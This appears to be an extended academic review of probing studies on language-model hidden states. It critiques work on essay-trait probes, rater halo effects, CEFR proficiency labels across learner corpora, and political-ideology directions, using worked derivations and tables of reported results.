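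| Predictor | Mean over tasks | Holistic score | Organisation | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAES | 0.597 | 0.679 | 0.543 | 0.476 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, linear probe | 0.622 | 0.689 | 0.565 | 0.549 |
| Qwen3-8B, linear probe | 0.654 | 0.709 | 0.590 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3-8B, neural-network probe | 0.554 | 0.689 | 0.296 | 0.325 |
| Llama-2-7B, linear probe | 0.652 | 0.698 | 0.658 | 0.546 |
| Llama-2-7B, linear probe, essay only | 0.527 | 0.579 | 0.412 | 0.374 |

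The comparison with KAES is unfair because Chi and colleagues chose the best head by its score on the test essays. They acknowledge this and do not claim to outperform earlier systems. As a rough estimate, if 1,024 independent heads were equally good and their test scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best would score about 0.065 above the average, which is more than Llama-2's 0.055 lead over KAES. The heads all process the same essays, so their scores aren't independent and the real advantage from choosing the best one may be smaller. Choosing the head by its scores on the seven training tasks would have avoided the problem.

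The neural-network probes did worse than the linear probes, which Chi and colleagues take as a sign that models encode the traits linearly. But a network can also compute a weighted sum, so the likely cause is its training. The networks nearly matched the linear probes on the holistic score, which is marked in all eight tasks. They did much worse on organisation and conventions, which are marked in only four, so they probably had too little data to generalise from. The results do show that a linear probe was enough to reach these scores.

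The last row of the table is more relevant to what a model represents when it simply reads. Removing both the writing task and the instruction lowered mean QWK for Llama-2 from 0.652 to 0.527. Removing only the instruction lowered it to 0.541, and removing only the writing task, to 0.576. Much of what the probes decode therefore depends on asking the model to evaluate the essay. The drop may exaggerate this dependence, because removing the instruction also moves the probe to the end of the essay, where the hidden state mainly serves to predict what comes next.

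The study is fairly strong convergent evidence, since a probe for one trait works to some extent on tasks it wasn't trained on. Conventions are a partial exception. When Chi and colleagues left task 7 out of the training data for Llama-2, QWK for conventions on task 8 rose by 23%, so marks for the same trait may not measure quite the same thing in different tasks.

Discriminant evidence is scarcer. Chi and colleagues report how well each trait's probe predicts its own trait, but not how well it predicts the others. They also used probes from eight heads to score every word of one essay, and probes from different heads gave high scores to different words. They conclude that the heads evaluate essays from different perspectives. However, the probes were trained only on final tokens, so their scores for earlier words may mean little.

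Their main evidence about separate traits is the cosine similarity between trait directions. For tasks 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8, the average cosine between the directions for different traits was above 0.8 in all three models they compared. For tasks 4, 5 and 7, it ranged from about 0.6 to more than 0.85, depending on the model. They also compared the directions for the same trait across tasks. The cosines were consistently above 0.7 for language and narrativity, but scattered or low for other traits.

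Their summary of the two comparisons is contradictory. They first say that the similarity between traits is lower than the similarity between tasks in most cases, but then conclude that traits within a task are more strongly related. The ranges they describe fit the conclusion better. If the conclusion is right, the direction for organisation in one task is more similar to the direction for word choice in the same task than to the direction for organisation in another task. That would be a poor result by Campbell and Fiske's standards, if the writing task is treated as the method.

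### Why trait directions look alike

The way Chi and colleagues calculated their directions can produce a cosine above 0.8 even if a model keeps the traits entirely separate, although such a cosine seems to favour a general quality direction. For every pair of scores on a trait, they subtracted the average hidden state of the lower-scoring essays from that of the higher-scoring ones. They then added up these differences and scaled the result to length 1.

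Assume that a model encodes grammar and vocabulary on orthogonal axes a and b, each of length 1, and that x and y have the same spread and correlate at r. Essays that are one unit better in grammar are then, on average, r units better in vocabulary. Subtracting the average hidden state of essays with poor grammar from that of essays with good grammar therefore gives a vector that points along

a + r·b

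and doing the same for vocabulary gives one that points along

r·a + b

The product of these two vectors is r + r = 2r, and each has a squared length of 1 + r², so

cosine = 2r / (1 + r²)

| Correlation between the traits in the essays | Cosine between the directions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 |

A moderate correlation of 0.5 is enough to produce a cosine of 0.8 between the two directions, even though the model's own axes are at right angles. Other information in the hidden states can raise the cosine further. For example, if better essays are also longer, both directions will include the same component for length.

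Chi and colleagues interpret high cosines as a sign that the traits are not independent in human evaluation, and the derivation supports that reading. High cosines are not evidence that the model merges the traits. Low cosines, such as those for Qwen3-8B on task 7, are more suggestive of separate representations, but noise also lowers cosines. The method weights every score equally, however few essays received it, so a few essays at the top or bottom of the scale can shift a direction considerably.

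Comparing the weights of linear probes would be more informative. In this example, a regression on h recovers a for grammar and b for vocabulary, because it estimates what predicts grammar when vocabulary stays the same. Apart from the effects of noise and the ridge penalty, the cosine between the two sets of weights is 0 however strongly grammar and vocabulary are correlated in the essays.

Researchers can also break the correlation by editing one trait at a time, as Huang and colleagues did. Their grammar and vocabulary directions had a cosine similarity of 0.49 after a correction for noise.

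### The halo effect

The marks may correlate because students with good grammar really have wider vocabularies, or because raters let their opinion of one trait influence their mark for another. When a rater's overall impression carries over into the marks for separate traits, it is called the halo effect. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, and Campbell and Fiske cite one of his examples, in which ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality had an implausibly high correlation of 0.63.

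Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, distinguish illusory halo, a rater bias, from true halo, the actual overlap between traits. They write that the bias can arise when a rater forms a general impression first, lets a single striking feature dominate, or does not keep the criteria apart.

Experiments can isolate the influence of one feature. Jansen and colleagues added spelling errors to some versions of four essays by learners of English, then had 51 trainee teachers assess them. The errors lowered the teachers' judgements of almost every other aspect of the texts. In a second study, teachers who had been warned about this bias showed less of it.

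Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, measured the effect on correlations. Four groups of 40 raters each scored a single trait in 2,000 school essays, so that no rater's mark for one trait could affect their mark for another. A fifth group scored all four traits. The last column applies the cosine formula to the marks from separate raters:

| Traits | Correlation, separate raters | Correlation, same raters | Cosine if the axes are orthogonal |
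|---|---|---|---|
| Development and organisation | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Development and voice | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Development and conventions | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Organisation and voice | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Organisation and conventions | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Voice and conventions | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Scoring all the traits together raised every correlation between traits, by 0.12 to 0.17. The raters were not randomly assigned to groups, but raters within each group agreed with one another about equally well, so a halo effect is the most plausible explanation. Correlations between the two groups' marks for the same trait ranged from 0.61 to 0.67, and three of the correlations between different traits in the fifth group were higher than any of these. By Campbell and Fiske's third criterion, those traits are not distinct.

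If the axes are orthogonal, even the separate raters' marks imply cosines that average 0.83, about what Chi and colleagues found in most tasks. The two sets of essays are different, so the match is only an illustration. Random errors in the marks lower the correlations in the table, so the true correlations, and hence the implied cosines, are higher.

Even with separate raters used to remove halo, Lai and colleagues concluded that the marks distinguished at most two dimensions rather than four abilities. These were conventions and everything else, with an estimated correlation of 0.85. Some common influence may remain, because raters who score a single trait can still react to the same striking features of an essay.

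Training may reduce the bias. Eckes and Jin looked for illusory halo among trained raters of TestDaF, a German examination for university applicants. They found no convincing case among 18 raters who used three criteria, and three likely cases among 12 raters who used nine. However, their statistical model gives each candidate one ability for all the criteria. It identifies halo raters by whether they treat easy and hard criteria alike, so it would not detect a rater who marks vocabulary more strictly than grammar but lets the score for one influence the score for the other. Most raters had also scored only a few dozen essays.

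A probe learns halo along with everything else in the marks. Suppose that grammar and vocabulary are unrelated in a set of essays, but raters add half of each trait to their mark for the other:

grammar mark = x + 0.5y
vocabulary mark = 0.5x + y

The best linear probes for these marks have weights a + 0.5b and 0.5a + b, with a cosine of 1/1.25 = 0.8. Regression does not remove the overlap here, because the overlap is in the marks the probes learn to predict. This gives a partial test of why the marks correlate. If the directions from differences in averages are alike but the probes' weights are not, the correlation probably comes from the essays. If the weights are alike too, either the raters mix the traits or the model has only one quality direction.

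Better labels would allow firmer conclusions. Bannò and colleagues knew of no public collection of English learners' writing with separate marks for each trait. Li and Ng (2024) published one the same year, *ICLE++*, which has 1,008 persuasive essays by university students from 16 countries, marked for ten traits. Most of the essays are 500 to 600 words long, so length can explain little of the variation in the marks. The marks are also finer than those in *ASAP++*, which combines the clarity, persuasiveness, development and coherence of a thesis under "content". But each annotator scored all ten traits, as in Lai and colleagues' fifth group, so halo remains possible. A probing study would ideally use different raters for different traits.

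### Scientific quality as several features

A researcher can also ask which parts of a hidden state predict an overall judgement, without starting from traits that examiners have defined. *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues, 2026) did this for computer science papers. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of learned directions, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Each autoencoder had about 16,000 features.

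McCoubrey and colleagues had two of Google's Gemma 2 models write a three-sentence summary of each paper and averaged the features over the summary. They then used a decision tree, which classifies papers by a series of yes-or-no tests on individual features, to distinguish papers in the top quarter on some measure from those in the bottom quarter. Guessing would be right half the time. For comparison, they trained a BERT classifier directly on text.

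| Measure | Decision trees, three settings (%) | BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of the paper | 65–72 | 65 |
| Prestige of the journal (SJR) | 73–76 | 81 |
| Journal's h-index, based on citations | 71–75 | 83 |

The trees relied on four kinds of features: research methods, publication type, field or technology, and academic language. A feature for surveys and literature reviews helped predict citations in all three settings. To predict journal prestige, the trees used features for mobile-phone standards, electricity grids and clinical trials, among others. McCoubrey and colleagues conclude that the models represent scientific quality along several dimensions.

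The results are consistent with a quality judgement that has several parts, but the method makes this result likely even if the model doesn't represent quality at all. A decision tree combines whichever features help it predict the labels, much as a linear probe can add up separate traits that the model itself never combines. The analysis might also have missed a general quality feature, because the model's own summaries reduce differences in how well the original abstracts were written.

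Many of the features are also just topics. A paper about mobile phones may be more likely to appear in a particular group of journals, but its subject doesn't make it better. To separate topic from quality, researchers would need to compare papers on the same subject, of the same type and from the same year, and have experts judge rigour, originality and clarity separately.

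## Socially defined properties: whose standard the labels record

Experts judge a paper's rigour by the standards of their field, and examiners grade a letter by the CEFR. People set both standards and could have set them differently. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan give this as one reason to doubt that standard probing methods will work on proficiency.

### Social, subjective and arbitrary

A property is socially defined if what counts as having it depends on a group's agreements or habits. The proficiency level B2 is an example. The Council of Europe wrote the level descriptions, examination boards turn them into tasks and marking schemes, and trained raters apply those schemes to letters. If the Council had chosen five levels instead of six, or had given grammar more weight, some letters now rated B2 would be at a different level, even with the same text.

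A rater can be wrong about B2 in a way that a person can't be wrong about whether they find a joke funny. If a rater gives B2 to a list of unconnected phrases, a colleague can show the mistake by pointing to the level's description. The descriptions still leave room for judgement. *Towards Ontology-Based Descriptions of Conversations with Qualitatively-Defined Concepts* (2025) calls them often subjective, and reports an agreement of only 0.41 between annotators who gave CEFR levels to the same sentences. Agreement on whole letters may be higher, because the levels describe what a person can do and a single sentence is little evidence of that.

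B2 isn't arbitrary, because some learners can support an argument over several paragraphs and others can't, whatever scale is used. But people set by convention which of these differences count, how much each one counts, and where one level ends and the next begins. Similarly, people mature whatever the law says, but legislators chose eighteen as the age of majority. An official can apply that threshold by checking a date of birth, whereas a rater has to interpret the B2 boundary again for every letter. *CEFR Level Assessment across Languages and Text Granularities* (2026) describes the boundaries between neighbouring levels as often ambiguous.

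### How nine corpora arrive at a level

The nine corpora that Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan used to test proficiency probes come from a collection of 505,807 texts in 13 languages, which Imperial, Barayan and colleagues (2025), in *UniversalCEFR*, put together from 26 sources. The nine corpora arrive at their levels in different ways:

| Corpus | Language | Texts | Basis of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
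| ZAEBUC | Arabic | 209 | Rounded average of three raters |
| CEFR-ASAG | English | 299 | Rounded average of three raters |
| MERLIN (three corpora) | Czech, German, Italian | 439, 1,033, 806 | Standardised examinations in Prague and Frankfurt |
| ICLE500 | English | 488 | Pairwise comparisons by 37 judges, converted to levels |
| COPLE2 | Portuguese | 942 | Language-school tests and accreditation examinations |
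| PEAPL2 | Portuguese | 481 | Level of the writer's course |
| ELLE | Estonian | 1,352 | Not stated |

Suppose a learner in the third week of a B2 course writes an essay that most raters would put at B1. PEAPL2's procedure would label the essay B2, and ZAEBUC's would label it B1. Its level in ICLE500 would depend on how it ranked against the other essays and on where the corpus's creators put the cut-offs, since a ranking alone doesn't determine where B1 begins.

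*Towards interpretable models for language proficiency assessment* (Allkivi, 2026) describes Estonian examination texts from the platform that also supplied ELLE. Each text is labelled with the level of the examination its writer sat, if it earned at least 60% of the marks. ELLE's labels may have the same origin, since they run from A2 to C1, the levels that Estonia's national examinations test. If so, a text that an able learner wrote for the B1 examination was labelled B1 however good it was. The label also reflects the writing task. The examinations ask for about 30 words at A2, 100 at B1 and 250 at C1. The A2 texts are letters and stories, while the C1 texts are all arguments.

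The standard can change even within one country. Allkivi found that texts from 2017–2020 were more complex than texts from 2010, and the examiners had revised the C1 tasks and grading instructions in between.

COPLE2 has 236 texts each at A1 and A2, 163 each at B1 and B2, and 72 each at C1 and C2. Examinations are unlikely to produce three equal pairs by chance. Someone may have balanced the sample, or the original labels may have distinguished only three broad bands, which someone later split in half. If the bands were split, the difference between A1 and A2 in this corpus might mean very little.

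These differences may already show up in results. Imperial and colleagues fine-tuned three language models, training them further on labelled texts, to predict CEFR levels. They report weighted F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many of a level's texts a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that level. The models scored 87 to 89 on Estonian and only 29 to 34 on Portuguese, where all the texts come from COPLE2 and PEAPL2. The Portuguese texts cover six levels and the Estonian ones four, which explains part of the gap. But we would also expect Estonian to score higher if each Estonian level had its own tasks and text lengths and many of the Portuguese labels carried little information about the individual text.

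"B1" therefore has related but different meanings across corpora. Imperial and colleagues found no standard method of expert annotation across their sources, and nearly half of the corpora lack information about who the annotators were and how well they agreed. In *Crowdsourced comparative judgement for evaluating learner texts*, Thwaites, Vandeweerd and Paquot (2025) write that few learner corpora contain reliable and valid text ratings. Their results support pairwise comparison, the method behind ICLE500. Judges from a crowdsourcing platform were almost as reliable as linguists, and their rankings agreed with other measures of proficiency almost as well as the linguists' did.

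A difference in standards can greatly lower a probe's score, even without any random error. Suppose learners are spread evenly along the scale and one examination board sets every boundary half a level higher than another. The two boards will disagree about the level of half of all letters. A probe that learned the first board's standard perfectly would give the wrong level to half of the second board's letters, although it would still rank them correctly.

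### Can a model learn a practice from text?

A sceptic could go further and argue that no language model can represent a CEFR level at all:

1. What makes a letter B1 is a practice, made up of descriptions, examinations and raters. The standard is not in the letter.
2. A language model learns only from text, and when it processes a letter it receives only the letter.
3. Its hidden states can therefore contain only features of the letter that correlate with B1, such as length or the range of verb forms.
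4. So no hidden state represents B1 itself.

The third step doesn't follow from the second, because the text a model learns from includes records of rating practice. The Council of Europe publishes descriptions of the levels, examination boards publish sample answers with marks and comments, and coursebooks print their level on the cover. A model could learn from these how raters assign a level to a letter. Human raters are in a similar position, since after training they too have only the letter in front of them.

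The sceptic is right about labels that depend on something outside the text. The text of a PEAPL2 essay does not determine which course its writer attended, so a model can only estimate the course from the writing. The sceptic can also reply that the written record is incomplete. Raters learn partly by marking sample letters and discussing the results with colleagues, and much of what they learn may never be written down.

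Whether models have learned the practice is an empirical question. Benedetto and colleagues (2025) studied how accurately language models encode and apply the CEFR. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan cite their work as evidence that generated text tends to drift towards the middle levels, which makes the models poorly suited to beginners and advanced learners. The framework also has no single official wording for a model to learn. According to *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025), the framework describes its levels in several ways, including a global scale that summarises each level in three or four sentences for non-specialists.

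Imperial and colleagues asked three models for the level of a text, with and without the official descriptions of writing at each level. The scores are weighted F1, averaged over 13 languages:

| Model | No descriptions | Descriptions in English | Descriptions in the text's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1, 7B | 34.2 | 32.9 | 34.7 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 38.8 | 43.2 | 40.2 |
| EuroLLM, 9B | 24.4 | 26.7 | 25.5 |

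Always guessing the most common level would score 19.3. All three models beat that without descriptions of the levels, so they had learned something about the levels in training. Adding the descriptions raised scores by at most 4.4 points, which suggests that knowing the official wording is a small part of applying the standard. The fine-tuned models averaged 60 to 63, but some of their advantage may come from learning patterns specific to particular corpora.

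The test is rough because it mixes learners' writing with texts written for learners to read, and in some languages the texts are single sentences. Larger models may do better. A model's hidden states may also contain more information about a text's level than its answer does.

Voting is another social practice that models learn about only through text. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models the age, education, region, income and a few other attributes of Czech survey respondents, and asked how likely each person was to vote for each party. The combined predictions came close to the official result of the 2021 election and reproduced the known party blocs. The training data extend past the election, so the models may have partly recalled the published result.

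### Political ideology in hidden states

Political ideology is the most thoroughly probed property of this kind. What counts as conservative differs between countries and changes over time. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for the American liberal–conservative scale in three models with about 7 billion parameters. Their labels were DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists calculate from the recorded votes of members of Congress. Members who usually vote together get similar scores, and members who seldom do get scores that are far apart. The main dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

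Kim and colleagues prompted each model to write a statement by each of the 552 politicians with scores for the Congress of 2019–2021, naming the politician in the prompt. They recorded the output of every attention head just before the statement began, then trained a ridge regression probe on each head with half of the politicians and tested it on the other half. They then applied the 32 best probes, without retraining, to prompts that asked for text from 400 news outlets. The outlets' labels came from Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates articles from left to right.

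Finally, they used the probes' weights to steer the models as they wrote about nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. GPT-4o rated the slant of the results, after its ratings on a sample had closely matched those of ten people with mixed political views. The figures in the first two rows are rank correlations:

| | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians, best single head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
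| News outlets, probes trained on politicians | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |
| Correlation of steering strength with rated slant | 0.607 | 0.396 | 0.381 |

Neural-network probes did about as well as linear ones. With randomly shuffled scores, the best head reached only about 0.15, so choosing the best of about a thousand heads explains little of the result. At steering strengths above 30 in either direction, fewer than 40% of the texts were coherent.

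A correlation of 0.85 is weaker evidence of a graded scale than it looks, because the politicians belong to two parties. Assume that the parties are equally large and do not overlap on the scale, which is close to the truth for this Congress. If a probe separates the parties perfectly and has a rank correlation of r within each of them, its overall rank correlation is

0.75 + 0.25r

A probe that detects only party would therefore reach 0.75. Llama-2's 0.854 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42 within each party, which is evidence of some grading but much weaker than the overall figure suggests. The transfer to news outlets is useful because outlets have no party membership to detect.

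The probes also depend on what the models know about named people. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment and added a control in which the model only had to spell the politician's name backwards. Probes trained on those hidden states still reached 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for the political prompt. By the calculation above, recognising each politician's party would be enough to explain the control result.

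### Outside American politics

Kim and colleagues also tested the American probes on 411 parties in other countries. The rank correlation was 0.53 overall and about 0.9 in New Zealand, Australia and Canada, but it was weak or even negative in some other countries. A direction that fits one country's politics can therefore fit another's poorly, even though people use the words "left" and "right" in both.

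Nourji trained new probes on 695 members of the European Parliament of 1999–2004, with scores that political scientists had derived from votes in much the same way. The best heads reached 0.42, 0.67 and 0.46 in three models. Probes for American politicians of the same years reached 0.80 to 0.87, so the age of the data can't be the main reason for the lower figures. Nourji suggests that models may have read less about European members, that much of the text about them is not in English, and that the European scale may not correspond to the American one. A further reason, judging by the two-party arithmetic, is that a parliament with many party groups has no single division that would produce 0.75 by itself.

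The attention heads that worked best for Congress also tended to work best for the European Parliament, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. This suggests that models process the two kinds of politics in similar places. It doesn't show that they use the same direction for both, because Nourji trained separate probes for each legislature.

Even within American politics, a single axis may be too simple. Nourji reports that Zhang's *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* found that the learned direction carried over to detecting political bias but not to simulating voters' preferences. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues argue that single-axis concepts can mix up different things, and use several dimensions instead.

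### Why ideology may be easier than proficiency

The ideology studies partly answer the sceptic. They show that a model that has processed only text can have hidden states that predict a scale made by a social practice, and that steering along the corresponding direction changes what the model writes. But proficiency is a harder case in several respects.

Members of Congress are named, and newspapers, opponents and encyclopedias have written about many members' political positions, so the model can draw on what it learned from those texts. Nobody has written about the anonymous learner whose letter is in MERLIN, so the model has to work out the level from the letter itself. The fairest comparison in politics would be predicting a politician's score from an unsigned speech. Kim and colleagues came closest by applying their probes word by word to essays that the models had written. The probes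 marked a passage on the benefits of immigration as liberal and one on its problems as conservative, but these are examples rather than a systematic test.

The ideology labels are also more uniform. The scores of all 552 politicians come from one calculation on one body of votes, and no rater has to decide how conservative a vote is. The nine learner corpora use at least four labelling procedures, most of which rely on somebody's judgement.

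American politics is also unusually close to one-dimensional. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that Americans' party identity and their views on separate issues have increasingly lined up along a single left–right axis. In writing, someone can be good at organisation but weak at grammar, as Ana is in her letter, which flows well but is full of errors. The poor results in some countries could be a better guide to how a probe for one institution's B1 would perform on another institution's B1.

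### When raters legitimately disagree

Some disagreement between raters is error. For example, a rater who overlooked the second page of a letter would change the mark once told. Other disagreement remains even after both raters have read everything and consulted the descriptions, which don't specify how far good organisation makes up for weak grammar. Averaging over enough raters removes random errors, but it also turns legitimate disagreement into a compromise that may match nobody's standard.

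Ana and Ben, the two learners at B1, show what gets lost. On a scale where 3 is B1, Ana had 4 for complexity, 1 for accuracy and 4 for fluency, and Ben had 2, 5 and 2. Suppose one rater counts accuracy double and another counts fluency double:

| | Accuracy double | Fluency double | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.5 | 3.25 | 2.9 |
| Ben | 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.1 |

Both averages round to B1. The two raters disagree about which learner is better, and the corpus would contain no trace of it.

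The choice of raters then becomes part of the definition. Ad Fontes Media has at least three people rate each article, one each from the left, centre and right, because readers' politics affect what they perceive as slanted. A panel with two raters from the right would put the neutral point somewhere else. Ratings of language may also depend on who the raters are. In *Comparative judgment in L2 writing assessment*, Thwaites, Jadoulle and Paquot (2025) had people from a crowdsourcing platform, members of the linguistic community, and trained raters compare the same 25 English essays and comment on each decision. Judging by their comments, the three groups produced scales that differed in validity.

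An alternative to averaging is to model the raters. A probe could predict the mark that rater r would give to a text with hidden state h as

mark from rater r = (w + dᵣ)·h + bᵣ

Here w is the direction that all the raters share, bᵣ is how generous rater r is, and dᵣ is how the rater's priorities depart from the shared ones. A penalty on the size of dᵣ, like the one in ridge regression, keeps it near zero unless a larger departure fits the marks substantially better. Raters who differ only in bᵣ have the same idea of proficiency but vary in strictness, while raters who differ in dᵣ value different things. A probe trained on average marks can't distinguish these cases, because it learns only w plus the average of the departures.

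This approach needs each rater's marks rather than rounded averages, such as the labels in ZAEBUC and CEFR-ASAG. It works best when several raters have marked the same texts. The amount of data is also a problem, since a hidden state has thousands of entries and ZAEBUC has 209 texts. One way to reduce the problem is to let raters differ only in how they weigh a few trait scores, such as accuracy and fluency, which leaves only a few numbers to estimate per rater.

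An examination board must issue one level per candidate, so someone has to decide whose priorities prevail when raters disagree. A researcher who studies hidden states doesn't have to settle on one level, and can test whether a model's hidden states predict which letters raters will disagree about. If they do, the hidden states contain information about how people grade that a single CEFR level per letter leaves out.

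## Whether a proficiency probe transfers to new corpora and languages

A probe can match one institution's levels without detecting anything about proficiency. If all the B1 candidates answered the B1 writing tasks, the probe can predict the level by recognising the task. If a researcher pools several corpora, it can also use the language as a cue, because the Italian texts may be mostly at A2 and B1 and the English ones mostly at B2 and above. Neither shortcut works on a new corpus with unfamiliar tasks in an unfamiliar language. A probe that still ranked those texts in roughly the right order would be much stronger evidence that hidden states contain information about proficiency. Most published results come from easier tests.

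### High scores within one collection

Ahlers and colleagues report that, for German, their network probe on the last layer of Llama-3-8B predicted the exact level for 65.8% of the test texts and came within one level for 99.2%. The QWK calculated from their table of true and predicted levels for 120 texts, 20 at each level, is 0.94.

The same table suggests that the probe may be using differences between text sources. The main source changes from the language model Claude to MERLIN after A1, and from MERLIN to the Falko corpus after B2.

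| Neighbouring levels | Confusions between them | Does the main source change? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 6 | Yes |
| A2 and B1 | 9 | No |
| B1 and B2 | 10 | No |
| B2 and C1 | 4 | Yes |
| C1 and C2 | 11 | No |

The probe made the fewest errors at the two boundaries where the source changes. Counts this small could differ by chance, but a probe that distinguished texts by source would produce the same pattern.

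The sources would be easy to recognise, for example by text length. Ahlers and colleagues asked Claude for A1 texts of about 600 words, while the Estonian state examination requires about 30 words at A2. Falko's essays have another weakness as labelled data, because their levels come from the writer's score on a separate German test. An essay by someone who scored 80 to 89 counts as C1, whatever the essay is like. The C2 group also includes 58 summaries by native speakers.

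Ahlers and colleagues also asked a chat version of the model for each text's level, with one example text per level in the prompt. It was right 59.3% of the time, and they conclude that the hidden states contain information missing from the model's answers. But the probe had trained on more than a thousand labelled texts, compared with the six in the prompt, and could learn from them what each source looks like.

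Muñoz Sánchez, Alfter and colleagues (2024), in *Jingle BERT, Frozen All the Way*, found the same kind of shortcut in English. They fine-tuned BERT models on learner essays and got weighted F1 scores of 0.975 for English, 0.722 for Swedish and 0.555 for French. At least two professional raters had graded every French essay, whereas the English levels came from how far a learner had progressed on an online course. Each stage of that course had its own writing tasks. Most of the A1 essays open with a greeting and address someone called Anna, which may explain why the model classified them almost perfectly.

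The Swedish essays have a similar problem. They come from an introductory course for refugees, a preparatory course for future students and a university entrance test in which every essay was about stress. Another reason French was harder is that its essays are spread more evenly over the levels. Even so, the model did best on the corpus whose labels were least related to the essays.

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues also kept BERT unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its last layer, which amounts to a linear probe. Weighted F1 fell to 0.319 for English, 0.188 for Swedish and 0.443 for French. Answering "A1" every time would have scored 0.30 on the English essays. The classifier may have needed more training, because it used a learning rate suited to fine-tuning. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a fine-tuned model's score as evidence of what the original model encoded.

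### From German to Italian and Czech

Research on transfer between languages began with simpler predictors. Vajjala and Rama (2018), in *Experiments with Universal CEFR Classification*, trained classifiers on the German part of MERLIN and tested them on the Italian and Czech parts. German words are no help with Czech, so they counted sequences of word classes, such as article–adjective–noun, and types of dependency link. The table gives weighted F1:

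| Features | Italian, trained on Italian | Italian, trained on German | Czech, trained on Czech | Czech, trained on German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text length | 0.578 | 0.553 | 0.587 | 0.487 |
| Word-class sequences | 0.825 | 0.758 | 0.699 | 0.649 |
| Dependency links | 0.813 | 0.624 | 0.704 | 0.653 |

Word-class sequences lost less than a tenth of their score in both languages. Vajjala and Rama print the full predictions for the best feature set in each language, which give a QWK of 0.61 for Italian and 0.64 for Czech. Some of learners' sentence patterns therefore seem to correspond to the same proficiency levels in all three languages, at least within one examination project that used similar writing tasks throughout.

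Hidden states did not transfer nearly as well. In *Are pre-trained text representations useful for multilingual and multi-dimensional language proficiency modeling?*, Rama and Vajjala (2021) tested multilingual BERT and LASER, an embedding model that places sentences from many languages in one space, on the same corpus. Fine-tuning multilingual BERT on all three languages together raised weighted F1 for Czech from 0.669 to 0.718 compared with training on Czech alone, and lowered it for German and Italian by 0.01 or less. But when they trained on German and tested on the other two languages, they found neither model's representations useful, and word-class sequences again did best on most aspects of proficiency.

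Differences in how examiners graded cannot explain why the hidden states did worse, because the texts and labels were the same for every predictor. A more likely reason is that hidden states contain a lot of information about particular words and the language itself, and training only on German does not penalize a classifier for relying on what is specific to German. Word-class counts leave out most of that information. However, the experiment used models from 2018 and 2019, and took multilingual BERT's hidden states only from the last layer.

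### Nine corpora, one left out at a time

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan ran the broadest test so far, using seven embedding models of 0.3 to 8 billion parameters and 6,049 texts in seven languages. They trained all five types of probe on every fifth layer of each model, first on a random split of the nine corpora and then with one corpus held out at a time. Their surface baseline combined many small decision trees and used only three simple measures of length.

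| QWK | Random split | Held-out corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Surface baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Probes, average over all layers | 0.587 | 0.359 |
| Probes, average at the best layer | 0.656 | 0.437 |
| Best single combination | 0.740 | 0.520 |

The averages in the second and third rows cover all seven models. Across all layers, the probes' score falls by 39%, to only slightly above the baseline. For the three Qwen models, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan report a fall from 0.643 to 0.369, or 43%.

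They conclude that probing does not reliably find a language-general proficiency score, and that the probes overfit to properties of each corpus, such as its language and topics. They note that the probes for school essays, by contrast, worked well on new writing tasks, but that those essays all came from similar groups of American students.

The average over all layers understates how well the probes can transfer, because it includes layers that nobody would choose to use. At the best layer, the probes beat the baseline by 0.21 in the random split and by 0.10 in the held-out test, so they keep about half of their advantage. This somewhat overstates transfer, because Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan picked the best layer by its scores on the held-out corpora. A fair procedure would pick the layer using the eight training corpora and then test it once on the ninth.

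The highest held-out score, 0.520, comes from a linear regression probe on E5-Large, a multilingual model with 0.6 billion parameters. The same type of probe scored 0.640 in the random split, so the drop was 19%, compared with 25% for the baseline. On E5-Large, a network classifier did better in the random split (0.696) but worse on held-out corpora (0.451), as one would expect if the more flexible probe had learned more about individual corpora. The pattern didn't hold on Qwen3-8B, where the network regression probe transferred best, at 0.512.

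The probes were worse at predicting exact levels in the held-out test than their QWK scores suggest. Their macro-F1, which gives every level equal weight, averaged 0.254 over all layers, while the baseline scored 0.257.

Larger models didn't solve the problem. From the smallest to the largest of the three Qwen models, the held-out average rose from 0.427 to 0.453 at the best layer and fell from 0.384 to 0.352 over all layers. In *A Benchmark Study of Multi-Granular CEFR Level Assessment*, Matsumura and Arase also found that model size made little consistent difference when they fine-tuned on English reference texts. One of their smaller models, RoBERTa-base, did best on whole documents with a macro-F1 of 0.90, while BERT-large reached 0.77. They had only 93 test documents, so some of that gap may be chance.

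### How much of the fall comes from the test

The surface baseline, which uses no hidden states, lost a quarter of its score, so something about the held-out test must make prediction harder for any method. If the probes had lost the same proportion, their average would have fallen from 0.587 to 0.44. Only the further drop to 0.36 needs an explanation specific to the probes.

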